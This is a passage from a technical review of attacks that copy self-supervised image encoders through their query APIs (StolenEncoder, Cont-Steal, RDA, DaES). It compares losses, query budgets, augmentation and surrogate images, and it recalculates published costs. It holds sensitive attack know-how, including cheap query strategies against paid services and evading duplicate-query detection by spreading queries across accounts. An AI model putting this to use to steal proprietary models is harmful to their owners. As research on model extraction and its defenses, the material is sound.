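MSE does better than InfoNCE below about 10,000 queries and worse above that, where it barely improves with more queries. SoftNN, which uses negatives as InfoNCE does, roughly matches MSE with few queries and InfoNCE with many. InfoNCE's weakness with few queries may therefore be due more to ignoring vector length than to using negatives. With many queries, InfoNCE and SoftNN both scored about 10 points higher than MSE, which is good evidence that negatives helped there.

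The number of queries at which InfoNCE overtakes MSE varies. With the SVHN target, InfoNCE was already ahead at 9,000 queries. Augmentation can also raise the crossing point when every view uses up a query. In a test of defenses, Dziedzic and colleagues gave an InfoNCE attacker 9,000 queries with two augmented views per image, and the copy of the undefended encoder reached about 53% on CIFAR10. An MSE copy made with 9,000 queries reached 66.3%. If each view counted as a query, the InfoNCE attacker had only 4,500 different images.

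Wu and colleagues ran the best-controlled test, in which only the loss varied. They trained every surrogate on the same 2,500 images and the same averaged embeddings from the target, a CIFAR10 encoder.

| Loss | Average of seven tasks | CIFAR10 | GTSRB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 61.0% | 65.7% | 32.8% | 63.0% |
| Cosine similarity | 72.5% | 80.2% | 55.5% | 75.9% |
| InfoNCE | 69.4% | 74.0% | 58.8% | 68.9% |
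| Negatives from both encoders | 72.2% | 75.5% | 65.8% | 71.2% |

With only 2,500 images, cosine similarity without negatives does better here than InfoNCE, which is well ahead of MSE. InfoNCE's lead over MSE seems to contradict Dziedzic and colleagues, but changing the distance from Euclidean to cosine accounts for the whole improvement in the average, and adding negatives then lowers the average slightly. Wu and colleagues' Euclidean losses performed unusually badly in general, so their MSE result is a poor baseline for judging negatives. Comparing InfoNCE with cosine similarity is more informative, and supports the view that negatives bring no overall benefit when images are scarce.

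The average combines very different results across tasks. Compared with cosine similarity, a contrastive loss with negatives from both encoders raised accuracy by 10 points on traffic signs but lowered it by about 5 points on CIFAR10 and SVHN. Wu and colleagues suggest that losses without negatives overfit the surrogate images, which would help on tasks with similar images but hurt on traffic signs, which look different.

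Another possible explanation is that negatives tend to push images too far apart. A CIFAR10 encoder already separates CIFAR10 images well, so a surrogate that departs from its arrangement is likely to lose accuracy on that task. But the encoder was not trained to separate different traffic signs and may place them close together. A surrogate that spreads them out could be easier to classify from, even though it is a less exact copy. Agreement scores for the two surrogates on GTSRB would help test this, but Wu and colleagues report only accuracy.

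Their rerun of the complete Cont-Steal attack shows the same pattern. Its copies averaged 88.5% of the target's accuracy over the seven tasks, compared with 82.1% for StolenEncoder. About 70% of that lead came from traffic signs, where Cont-Steal reached 95.6% of the target's accuracy and StolenEncoder reached 63.7%. StolenEncoder did slightly better on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with a hundredth of the queries.

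## Using augmented images to save queries

StolenEncoder, by Liu and colleagues, needs so few queries because the attacker sends each image to the target encoder only once, then trains the copy to match the returned embedding on every altered version of that image.

### The StolenEncoder loss

Let $D$ be the surrogate dataset, with $|D|$ images, and let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be a randomly augmented view of image $x$. The first part of the loss is ordinary regression on the original images, with $d$ the $\ell_2$ distance by default:

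$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} d\big(f_t(x), f_s(x)\big)$$

With a small surrogate dataset, this term alone leads to overfitting. The obvious remedy is to match the target on augmented views as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_2' = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} d\big(f_t(\mathcal{A}(x)), f_s(\mathcal{A}(x))\big)$$

This remedy is expensive. The attacker makes a new view of every image in each pass over the data, and each view needs its own embedding from the target. Over $e$ passes the views cost $e|D|$ queries and the originals cost another $|D|$, for a total of $(e+1)|D|$. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the target's embedding of the view with its embedding of the original, which the attacker already has:

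$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} d\big(f_t(x), f_s(\mathcal{A}(x))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the augmented views. The total cost is now $|D|$ queries, however long the training lasts. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Send every image in $D$ to the target once and save the embeddings.
2. Give the surrogate random starting weights.
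3. For each batch of images, make one new view of each image, run the originals and the views through the surrogate, and compare both outputs with the saved embedding of the original.
4. Change the surrogate's weights to reduce $\mathcal{L}$, and repeat step 3 for $e$ passes.

Copying Clarifai's paid service made financial sense only because of the substitution. With Liu and colleagues' default of 100 passes, querying every view would have taken 505,000 queries instead of 5,000 and cost $1,616 instead of $16. The higher figure is well above the $932 they paid to embed their four classification datasets.

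The extra views increase the attacker's computing time, though, because the surrogate has to process two pictures for each image. When Wu and colleagues reran the attack with 2,500 images, 100 passes took 5.5 minutes, compared with 3.9 for plain regression.

### Accuracy with and without the substitution

Liu and colleagues compared three versions of the attack on a CIFAR10 encoder, using ImageNet pictures as queries and traffic sign classification (GTSRB) as the downstream task. The target encoder's accuracy was 80.67%.

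| Images | Training data | Queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Originals only | 1,500 | 44.47% |
| 1,500 | Views, each one queried | 151,500 | 76.71% |
| 1,500 | Views, with saved embeddings | 1,500 | 77.73% |
| 2,500 | Originals only | 2,500 | 51.50% |
| 2,500 | Views, each one queried | 252,500 | 79.11% |
| 2,500 | Views, with saved embeddings | 2,500 | 79.17% |

The version with fewer queries did slightly better at both sizes, though the differences could easily be due to chance. The 250,000 extra queries brought no improvement in this test. An attacker who can pay for more queries would do better to use them on new images. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of images in StolenEncoder from 2,500 to 25,000, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 rose from 71.98% to 76.23%.

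The 28-point gain over training on originals alone is harder to interpret, because the two versions may also have differed in how far they moved the surrogate's weights. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 20, so their full loss is roughly 21 times as large as $\mathcal{L}_1$ alone. With the plain gradient steps in their published algorithm, removing the augmented views also makes each step up to 21 times smaller. Even with the views, cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten lowered accuracy from 79.43% to 72.22%, and training for 10 passes instead of 100 lowered it to 51.11%, about the same as without views. The version trained on originals may therefore have been undertrained as well as short of data.

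Augmentation also helped in Wu and colleagues' experiments. They trained with Adam, so step size is unlikely to explain the improvement there. With 2,500 queries each, their plain regression copies averaged 64.0% of the target's accuracy over seven tasks, while their StolenEncoder copies, which used augmentation, averaged 82.1%. On traffic signs, the figures were 20.3% and 63.7%.

### The weight and the choice of alterations

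Setting $\lambda$ to 0 removes the augmented views. When Liu and colleagues raised $\lambda$, accuracy on traffic signs rose and then leveled off for all three target encoders, so an attacker doesn't need to tune it carefully. At $\lambda = 20$ the views carry about 95% of the total weight. A larger $\lambda$ also means larger steps, so the same caution about step size applies here.

By default, Liu and colleagues flip images horizontally, change their colors slightly (color jitter) and convert some to grayscale. They also tested every combination of these three alterations and random cropping, again with 2,500 images and the CIFAR10 target. All 15 combinations beat training on the originals alone by at least 20 percentage points. Accuracy ranged from 71.47% for cropping with grayscale to 79.94% for cropping, flipping and color jitter.

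The last column below, calculated from their results, shows how much accuracy changes on average when an alteration is added to each of the seven combinations of the other three.

| Alteration | Accuracy when used alone | Average change when added |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 76.86% | +2.8 points |
| Color jitter | 78.47% | +2.1 points |
| Grayscale | 76.15% | −0.8 points |
| Random crop | 74.82% | −0.9 points |

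Flipping and color jitter raised accuracy in all seven cases, while cropping and grayscale each lowered it in five, probably because they remove information. A crop may cut off the object that determined the original image's embedding, making the saved embedding a poor target for the cropped image.

Flipping alone surprisingly raises accuracy by 25 points, nearly as much as the default set of alterations. It adds only a mirror image of each picture, so the surrogate trains on at most 5,000 different pictures. If the benefit came mainly from the variety of views, flipping should do much worse than color jitter, which produces a slightly different picture every time. Larger training steps would explain the result more easily.

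### Whether the target ignores the alterations

The substitution rests on a premise, that the target gives nearly the same embedding to an image and its augmented view. The triangle inequality shows how much depends on it. For any surrogate,

$$|\mathcal{L}_2 - \mathcal{L}_2'| \;\le\; \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} d\big(f_t(x), f_t(\mathcal{A}(x))\big)$$

The free loss is almost the same as the expensive one when $\Delta$ is small, but it penalizes an exact copy when $\Delta$ is large. Suppose the target maps a photograph to $(3,4)$ and a gray version of it to $(3,5)$. An exact copy has $\mathcal{L}_1 = 0$ and $\mathcal{L}_2 = 1$, so with $\lambda = 20$ its total loss is 20. A surrogate that maps both pictures to $(3,4)$ has a total loss of 0. Training therefore tends to make the surrogate less sensitive to the alterations than the target is.

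Contrastive pre-training only partly supports the premise that augmented views of an image have similar embeddings. SimCLR trains the two views to match after the projection head, but customers receive the embedding from before it.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested a defense that flags two queries as views of one image if their outputs are close enough. When it compared embeddings with a distance threshold of 17, it missed 49% of the true pairs and falsely flagged 7.7% of the other queries. At a threshold of 19, it missed 26.4% and falsely flagged 28.2%. By this rough measure, two views of one image are usually closer together than unrelated images, but the distances overlap considerably.

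The defense worked better on the output of the projection head, but even there 21.3% of the true pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. These figures probably somewhat understate how well the premise holds for StolenEncoder, which compares an altered view with the original, while the defense compares two altered views.

Wu and colleagues argue that the premise is weaker when the attacker's images differ from the target's training data. Pre-training adjusts the encoder only on the training images, so nothing guarantees that it will produce similar embeddings for two views of an unfamiliar image. They made 500 augmented patches from each of five images, embedded them with a CIFAR10 encoder and plotted the results in two dimensions. Some patches landed far from the others from the same image, and some landed near patches from a different image. This evidence is only suggestive, because such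 plots distort distances and five images is a small sample. The patches were also crops, and StolenEncoder doesn't use cropping by default.

The best evidence for the substitution is still Liu and colleagues' direct comparison, in which it did not reduce accuracy even though the queries came from ImageNet and the target was trained on CIFAR10. But both datasets consist of photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects, so this was not a severe test. Repeating the comparison with house numbers or medical scans as queries would be more informative.

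The substitution may also work when the premise is only roughly true. A classifier for traffic signs should give the same answer in bright and dull light, so a surrogate that ignores brightness more than the target does may be just as accurate, though it is a less exact copy. GTSRB includes "keep left" and "keep right" signs, which are close to mirror images, and training with flips pushes the surrogate to give them similar embeddings. Liu and colleagues report accuracy but not agreement, so their results don't show whether the copy and the target make different mistakes.

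The argument for the premise is weaker or absent for encoders pre-trained in other ways. CLIP trains with random crops only, and it has to represent colors because captions often mention them. Liu and colleagues still used flips, color jitter and grayscale to copy CLIP, and the copy reached at least 93% of CLIP's accuracy on all four tasks. They did not compare it with a copy trained by querying every view, so the result does not show that the premise holds for CLIP.

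Training a masked-image encoder such as MAE does not push it to ignore alterations in the same way, since filling in missing pixels depends on the colors and positions of the visible ones. Before relying on an encoder to ignore alterations, an attacker could test it with 200 queries by sending a hundred images and one altered view of each, then comparing the embedding distances within pairs with those between different images.

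### Copies made without augmentation

Dziedzic and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, reporting that augmentation was not required to copy an ImageNet encoder with 50,000 to 250,000 queries. Their SoftNN copy of a CIFAR10 encoder, made with 9,000 unaltered images, came within about 2 points of the target's accuracy on CIFAR10.

The number of images accounts for much of the disagreement. Dziedzic and colleagues' smallest attack in these comparisons used 9,000 images, while Liu and colleagues used 2,500. The 9,000 images also came from the CIFAR10 test set, so they closely resembled the target's training data. Augmentation is most useful when images are scarce, and Dziedzic and colleagues' results at smaller budgets fit this. In one experiment, they copied a CIFAR10 encoder using SoftNN and unaltered CIFAR10 training images.

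| Queries | Copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 47.7% |
| 1,000 | 51.8% |
| 5,000 | 58.4% |
| 10,000 | 63.9% |
| 20,000 | 67.5% |
| Target | 67.3% |

The copy matched the target with 20,000 queries but was almost 20 points behind with 500. Dziedzic and colleagues suspect that performance drops so quickly at small query budgets because the attack lacks augmentation. Liu and colleagues give the same explanation for the poor results when using only the original images.

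Augmentation might still have helped, even if it was "not required". With 250,000 ImageNet pictures, the InfoNCE copy of the ImageNet encoder reached 80.0% on CIFAR10, while the target reached 90.3%, so the copy had plenty of room to improve. Dziedzic and colleagues trained some copies with altered queries and some without, but they did this to test watermarks and report only how well the watermark carried over.

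They also meant a different kind of augmentation. In their general algorithm, the attacker sends altered views to the target, sometimes two of the same image. StolenEncoder sends each image once, unaltered, so a defense that looks for two views of the same image would find none. The results are compatible if augmenting images on the attacker's own computer helps when the attacker has few images but is unnecessary with tens of thousands of suitable ones.

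### What Cont-Steal costs

Sha and colleagues put the total cost of copying a SimCLR encoder with Cont-Steal at $11.83, compared with $58.68 for training one from scratch. The $11.83 consists of $1.83 for 0.62 hours on a rented GPU and $10 for 10,000 queries, at an assumed price of $1 per 1,000. The query cost is the same for all four encoders they price.

That number does not fit their algorithm. Cont-Steal queries a new view of each image in every pass, so it needs $N \times L$ queries for $N$ images and $L$ passes. Their longest training in the experiments on dataset size is 100 passes. At that length, 10,000 queries would cover only 100 images, less than one batch of 128. Wu and colleagues use this formula and correctly count 250,000 queries for the published attack with 2,500 images and 100 passes.

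The $10 figure would be correct if the attacker bought one embedding for each of 10,000 images. That would be a different attack, in which the target's embedding in each pair stays fixed throughout training. The table gives the cost of the queries in several cases at Sha and colleagues' price.

| Images | Passes | Queries | Query bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, embeddings saved | any | 10,000 | $10 |
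| 2,500, new views | 100 | 250,000 | $250 |
| 50,000 (CIFAR10 training set), new views | 1 | 50,000 | $50 |
| 50,000 (CIFAR10 training set), new views | 100 | 5,000,000 | $5,000 |

The correction reverses the conclusion about cost. After paying for computing, the attacker can make about 57,000 queries before the total exceeds the $58.68 cost of training from scratch. Cont-Steal exceeds that number during its second pass through the CIFAR10 training set. Even the version with 2,500 images, which makes 250,000 queries, costs more than four times as much as training from scratch. At Google's 2026 price of $0.12 per 1,000 images, those queries would cost $30, but the queries for the full training set would still cost $600.

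Sha and colleagues also describe Cont-Steal as more query-efficient than regression, and their results support this claim more strongly. They copied a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, varying the share of the STL10 surrogate dataset they used and the number of passes over it. Regression needs one query per image, while Cont-Steal needs one per image per pass. The query counts below are multiples of the full dataset's size.

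| Attack | Share of dataset | Passes | Relative query cost | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 100% | 100 | 1 | 47.9% |
| Cont-Steal | 10% | 10 | 1 | 56.2% |
| Cont-Steal | 10% | 50 | 5 | 67.5% |
| Cont-Steal | 100% | 100 | 100 | 81.2% |

With the same number of queries, Cont-Steal is about 8 points ahead of plain regression. StolenEncoder is a much stronger competitor than plain regression. In Sha and colleagues' comparison of five methods, Cont-Steal's agreement using STL10 queries was only about 6 points higher than StolenEncoder's. If Cont-Steal made 100 passes, it used 100 times as many queries as StolenEncoder to gain those 6 points.

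Cont-Steal also relies on the invariance premise, even though it queries the target on new views, because the target and the surrogate receive different views of each image. Over 100 passes, the surrogate is trained to match up to 100 different target embeddings of the same image, and the best it can do is produce an embedding near their average direction. Much of the benefit of the extra queries may therefore come from making the training target for each image less erratic.

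Wu and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker doesn't need to query the target with altered images. In one version of their RDA attack, they saved one embedding of each unaltered image, as StolenEncoder does, and trained the copy on altered views. Their loss combined Cont-Steal's negatives with terms for matching the embeddings' direction and length. With 2,500 queries, their copies averaged 89.8% of the target's accuracy over seven tasks, slightly above the 88.5% they measured for Cont-Steal with 250,000.

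## Averaging several views into one training target

The standard version of RDA queries the target with several views of each image instead of one. The attacker averages the target's embeddings of those views, saves the average and trains the surrogate to match it. Wu and colleagues use ten views by default, which puts RDA's number of queries between StolenEncoder's and Cont-Steal's. RDA stands for "refine, discriminate and align", where refining is the averaging and the other two words describe the parts of the loss.

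### The prototype

For each image $x_i$, the attacker makes $n$ cropped and altered views $x_i^{(1)}, \dots, x_i^{(n)}$, sends them all to the target and computes

$$p_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} f_t\big(x_i^{(c)}\big)$$

Wu and colleagues call $p_i$ the image's prototype, a term from methods that represent a class by the mean embedding of its images. The prototypes stay fixed during training, so $N$ images with $n$ views each require $N \times n$ queries, regardless of how many passes the attacker makes. With 2,500 images and ten views each, the attacker makes 25,000 queries, which cost $3 at Google's 2026 price. Cont-Steal needs ten times as many queries for 100 passes over the same images.

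StolenEncoder saves one embedding per image, which may be far from the embeddings of most other views of that image, while Cont-Steal queries the target encoder for a new one in every training pass. The mean embedding of several views should be more typical of the image than the embedding of one view, and the attacker can save it and reuse it.

The benefit of averaging more views shrinks quickly. Suppose the embeddings of random views of one image scatter around a center $\mu$ with a mean squared distance of $\sigma^2$. The expected squared distance is $2\sigma^2$ between the embeddings of two random views, and $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$ between the embedding of a new view and the mean embedding of $n$ others. The second distance is $1.1\sigma^2$ for ten views and $\sigma^2$ for infinitely many, so ten views achieve 90% of the possible reduction. When Wu and colleagues varied $n$ from 1 to 100,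 accuracy stopped improving at about ten. They attribute this to the small surrogate dataset, but by this calculation more views would have helped little anyway.

Their direct evidence for prototypes is weak. They made 50 views of one picture and found that the views' embeddings were more similar to the prototype than to the embedding of the original picture. But they had computed the prototype by averaging the embeddings of those same 50 views, and the mean of a set of points always has the smallest total squared distance to them. A better test would use many images and compare each prototype with views that weren't used to compute it.

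Averaging also shortens vectors. If ten embeddings have length 1 and an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.5, their mean has length $\sqrt{0.55} \approx 0.74$. A surrogate that matches the prototypes exactly will return shorter embeddings than the service does, especially for images whose views have dissimilar embeddings. That would distort the results of a search index that ranks by Euclidean distance.

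### The discriminating and aligning losses

In each pass, the attacker makes $m$ new views of every image (five by default) and runs them through the surrogate. Let $s_{iq}$ be the surrogate's embedding of view $q$ of image $i$, and let $c$ be cosine similarity. For a batch of $N$ images, the discriminating loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_q e^{c(s_{iq},\,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_q\sum_{k\neq i}\left(e^{c(s_{iq},\,p_k)/\tau} + e^{c(s_{iq},\,s_{kq})/\tau}\right)}$$

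This is close to Cont-Steal's contrastive loss, with prototypes in place of newly bought embeddings.

The aligning loss compares each view only with its own prototype. It uses the average squared distance $a_i$ and the average cosine similarity $g_i$, which Wu and colleagues rescale to lie between 0 and 1:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_q \lVert s_{iq} - p_i\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log a_i - \log g_i\right)$$

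The full loss is $\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_D + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_A$, with both weights set to 1 by default. Wu and colleagues describe $a_i$ as measuring amplitude and $g_i$ as measuring angle. But squared distance depends on direction as well as length, so errors in direction affect both terms.

They added the logarithms because they thought an increase in squared error from 0.3 to 0.4 should raise the loss more than an increase from 0.8 to 0.9. With the logarithm, the two increases raise the loss by 0.29 and 0.12. For a single view, the gradient of $\log\lVert s-p\rVert^2$ with respect to $s$ has length $2/\lVert s-p\rVert$, so it grows as the error shrinks.

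| Distance from prototype | Gradient of squared error | Gradient of $\ell_2$ distance | Gradient of log squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 20 |

With squared error, the images that the surrogate fits worst have the most influence on training. Taking the logarithm of that error shifts the influence to the images it fits best, so an image it cannot fit has little effect on training. The gradient grows without limit near a perfect match, which could make training unstable, but a surrogate will rarely map five different crops to exactly the same point. The logarithm also makes the scale of the embeddings irrelevant, since doubling every embedding value only adds a constant to the loss.

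The logarithm in the angle term has the opposite effect. If the rescaling is $g = (1+\cos\theta)/2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, the slope of the loss is $\tan(\theta/2)$ with the logarithm and $\tfrac{1}{2}\sin\theta$ without it. The slopes are nearly equal at small angles, but at 120 degrees they are 1.73 and 0.43, so the logarithm mainly makes the loss steeper for images that the surrogate fits badly. The rule that Wu and colleagues wanted holds for $1/g$ but not for the angle.

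They tested the logarithms by replacing them with either plain terms or exponentials, which penalize large errors more heavily. Average accuracy over four tasks was 67.5% with logarithms, 66.3% with exponentials and 65.6% with plain terms. If the logarithms helped by penalizing small errors more heavily, the exponentials should have done worst, but the plain terms did. Each replacement also changes the weight of alignment relative to discrimination, which may matter more than the shape of the penalty.

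### Results with 2,500 images

In the main comparison, the target is a ResNet18 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR10, and the surrogate is also a ResNet18. Every attack uses the same 2,500 pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy as a percentage of the target's.

| Task | Regression | StolenEncoder | Cont-Steal | RDA, one view | RDA, ten views |
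|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2,500 | 2,500 | 250,000 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| CIFAR10 | 63.4 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 83.8 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR100 | 45.4 | 68.8 | 73.9 | 77.5 | 83.1 |
| STL10 | 60.3 | 76.3 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 85.6 |
| MNIST | 96.2 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 94.7 | 100.8 |
| GTSRB | 20.3 | 63.7 | 95.6 | 94.3 | 101.6 |
| SVHN | 68.3 | 92.0 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
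| Average | 64.0 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 89.8 | 93.7 |

RDA with ten views did best on all seven tasks. Wu and colleagues write that it can steal "nearly 100%" of the target's functionality, but for this target they base the claim on the last four tasks in the table. On the three tasks with photographs of objects, the copy reached only 83% to 86% of the target's accuracy. These tasks better show what the copy is missing, because the target was trained on such photographs and is about 91% accurate on CIFAR10.

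On harder tasks, RDA's lead over Cont-Steal was small. At telling apart 200 bird species, RDA reached 57.4% of the target's accuracy and Cont-Steal reached 54.9%. On 101 kinds of food, RDA reached 79.8% and Cont-Steal 79.3%. StolenEncoder was far behind on both, at 44.6% for birds and 40.0% for food.

RDA takes longer to train because the surrogate processes five views of each image. A hundred passes took 10.7 minutes, about twice as long as StolenEncoder took. RDA still led on CIFAR10 when Wu and colleagues trained the other copies for 300 passes, so the extra training time does not explain its lead.

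They also measured each surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR10 after every pass, using a nearest-neighbor classifier, and kept the best version. An attacker with only unlabeled images could not do this. Choosing versions this way probably inflates the CIFAR10 results slightly for every method without changing the ranking much.

### What each part of the loss contributes

Wu and colleagues trained copies with each part of the loss alone, keeping the ten-view prototypes. The table shows accuracy, with plain cosine similarity for comparison.

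| Loss | CIFAR10 | GTSRB | SVHN | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 80.2% | 55.5% | 75.9% | 72.54% |
| Discriminating only | 75.5% | 65.8% | 71.2% | 72.23% |
| Aligning only | 79.7% | 56.0% | 76.7% | 72.55% |
| Both | 79.4% | 62.8% | 73.7% | 73.28% |
| Target | about 91% | 61.8% | 73.8% | – |

The discriminating loss works better for traffic signs (GTSRB), and the aligning loss works better for house numbers (SVHN). With both losses, the copy's accuracy is within 1 point of the target's on each dataset. Raising $\lambda_2$, the weight of the aligning loss, from 0 to 10 improved accuracy on CIFAR10 and SVHN but reduced it on GTSRB. An attacker who knows which task they want to solve can choose $\lambda_2$ to suit it.

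Wu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to overfitting, because they think SVHN resembles Tiny ImageNet more than GTSRB does. Another of their experiments casts doubt on this, since training on similar images was evidently not enough to do well on house numbers. When they used 2,500 house-number images as the surrogate dataset, the copy's accuracy on SVHN was 68.8%, about 5 points lower than with Tiny ImageNet.

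On average, the full loss is only 0.7 points better than cosine similarity. That could be chance, because the paper reports CIFAR10 accuracies of both 78.50% and 79.39% for what appears to be the same default setup. The 7-point gain on traffic signs is more likely to be real.

The evidence that the aligning loss needs both its terms is also hard to interpret. Averaged over CIFAR10, CIFAR100, GTSRB and SVHN, accuracy is 63.9% with the discriminating loss alone, 61.8% with only the squared-distance term added, 63.0% with only the angle term added, and 65.0% with both. On GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, adding either term alone lowers accuracy to about 56%, but adding both, with one weighted five times as much as the other, gives 61% or 62%. For the second term to explain this difference, it would have to add at least 5 points at a fifth of the other's weight. Random variation between runs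 or some unreported difference in the setup seems more plausible.

### New images compared with extra views

An attacker with a fixed query budget can query more images or more views of each image. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the same budget, measuring accuracy on CIFAR10.

| Queries | Attack | Images | Views per image | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | RDA | 500 | 5 | 65.38% |
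| 2,500 | RDA | 625 | 4 | 67.07% |
| 2,500 | RDA | 1,250 | 2 | 71.44% |
| 2,500 | RDA | 2,500 | 1 | 76.36% |
| 2,500 | StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 1 | 71.98% |
| 25,000 | RDA | 2,500 | 10 | 78.50% |
| 25,000 | StolenEncoder | 25,000 | 1 | 76.23% |

At 2,500 queries, querying 2,500 images once each gives a copy 11 points more accurate than querying 500 images five times each. Part of this gap may come from the length of training. If every run made the default 100 passes, the copy trained on 500 images had only a fifth as many weight updates.

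A result by Xu and colleagues on graph encoders suggests another reason. They show that a surrogate will make nearly the same decisions as its target if it matches the target on the queried examples and every new example is close to a queried one in embedding space. Several crops of one photograph will usually cover less of that space than the same number of different photographs.

At 25,000 queries, RDA beats StolenEncoder by 2.3 points with a tenth of the images. This doesn't show that averaging was the best use of the queries, because the two attacks also use different losses. A direct test would compare this result with RDA trained on 25,000 images with one view of each, but that comparison is missing. With 2,500 queries, RDA already matched StolenEncoder's accuracy at 25,000. Using another 22,500 queries for extra views raised RDA's accuracy by 2.1 points, while StolenEncoder gained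 4.3 points from using the same number on new images. If new images helped RDA about as much, it would do better without averaging.

Averaging therefore makes most sense when suitable images are scarce, as they might be for an attacker interested in medical scans. It also makes the attack easier to detect, because the provider receives ten similar queries instead of one. Wu and colleagues suggest that providers could reject such queries, but note that an attacker might spread them over several accounts.

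### The loss and the averaging

Across seven tasks, StolenEncoder reaches an average of 82.1% of the target's accuracy. RDA with one view reaches 89.8% without any extra queries, and using ten views raises this to 93.7%. By this measure, averaging views accounts for about a third of RDA's gain over StolenEncoder.

The other two thirds of the gain cannot all be credited to RDA's new loss. The one-view version also trains on five altered views per image, while StolenEncoder trains on the original and one altered view. Wu and colleagues' version of StolenEncoder also did much worse than Liu and colleagues reported for the original, which inflates the gain. The choice of distance probably matters most. With everything else held fixed, including the prototypes, replacing squared error with cosine similarity raised average accuracy by 11.5 points. Then replacing cosine similarity with the full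 loss raised it by another 0.7 points. StolenEncoder with cosine similarity would be a more informative baseline in Wu and colleagues' setup.

Extra views may help RDA because it trains the surrogate on crops, and an average over crops should suit them better than the embedding of the whole photograph. StolenEncoder gained nothing by querying every view, possibly because it doesn't crop by default and so has less of a mismatch to correct.

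If that is right, an attacker could try skipping the averaging, saving each view with its own embedding, and training the surrogate on those 25,000 pairs. This would take the same number of queries. An exact copy of the target would then have zero regression loss, whereas training on prototypes penalizes an exact copy whenever the target's embedding of a view differs from the average.

### Attempts to reduce the data further

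Wu and colleagues propose saving more queries by grouping similar images and giving each group a single prototype. The surrogate might then learn to give similar images the same embedding even when the target separates them. For example, it might fail to distinguish two bird species photographed against the same kind of background.

The DaES attack, introduced by Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025) in *Data-Free Encoder Stealing Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, uses no real images. It trains a second network to generate synthetic images and queries the target with them. Training this generator requires gradients that describe how the target's embeddings respond to small changes in an image. The attacker cannot compute these gradients without the target's weights, so DaES estimates them from the embeddings the service returns.

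Zhang and colleagues report accuracy up to 6.20% above the previous state of the art. That figure is a maximum over several experiments, so it gives little information about the typical gain, and it does not show that DaES would beat RDA when the attacker has real images. Zhang and colleagues argue that images resembling the target's training data are expensive and difficult to obtain. This is a weak objection to RDA for encoders of everyday photographs, because RDA copied a CIFAR10 encoder fairly well using 2,500 pictures from a different public collection.

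## Surrogate images, architecture and starting weights

Besides a loss function, an attacker needs images to send to the target encoder, an architecture for the surrogate and starting weights. Published experiments cover the images and architecture fairly well but hardly cover the starting weights, even though anyone can download a good image encoder and start training from its weights.

### Images from inside and outside the training set

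Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs images like the target's training images. They copied three targets with images from three sources: the target's own training set, the test set of the same collection, and ImageNet. The attacker always had 5% as many images as the target's training set. The table gives accuracy on traffic signs (GTSRB).

| Target's training data | Target | Copy, target's training images | Copy, test images of the same collection | Copy, ImageNet |
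|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 74.97% | – | 73.81% | 74.57% |
| Food101 | 79.69% | 78.20% | 77.95% | 78.12% |
| CIFAR10 | 80.67% | 78.81% | 78.84% | 79.43% |

The copies of any one target differ by less than 0.8 points. The Food101 target was trained on photographs of 101 dishes, but ImageNet's pictures of animals and objects worked as well for copying it as more photographs of food did. On this task, an attacker who knows nothing about the training data can make an almost equally good copy.

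The choice of task may hide a difference between these sources, though. Traffic signs look like neither food nor animals, so none of the sources trains the copy on many similar images. Wu and colleagues tested more tasks, using their RDA attack to copy a CIFAR10 encoder with 2,500 images from one collection at a time.

| Surrogate images | CIFAR10 | GTSRB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 81.3% | 59.3% | 75.2% |
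| Tiny ImageNet | 79.4% | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| GTSRB | 68.5% | 54.8% | 73.7% |
| SVHN | 63.6% | 42.0% | 68.8% |
| Target | about 91% | 61.8% | 73.8% |

A copy trained on the same kind of images as the target scored only 2 points higher on CIFAR10 than one trained on Tiny ImageNet. When the downstream task was recognizing traffic signs, a copy trained on traffic signs scored 8 points lower than one trained on Tiny ImageNet.

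Wu and colleagues credit Tiny ImageNet's diversity, which makes sense. Traffic signs have few shapes and colors, so their embeddings probably fill a small part of the target's space, and the surrogate learns little about the rest. The target also never learned to tell signs apart, so it may give them similar embeddings, and the surrogate would then have to learn from small differences. Varied images teach the surrogate general features, such as edges and shapes, that also distinguish signs.

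In contrast, a copy that Dziedzic and colleagues made with 5,000 house-number queries recognized house numbers better than its target did. They used a different loss and target, so it remains unclear whether querying with images from a narrow dataset helps the copy on that dataset's task.

### Gray pictures of clothing

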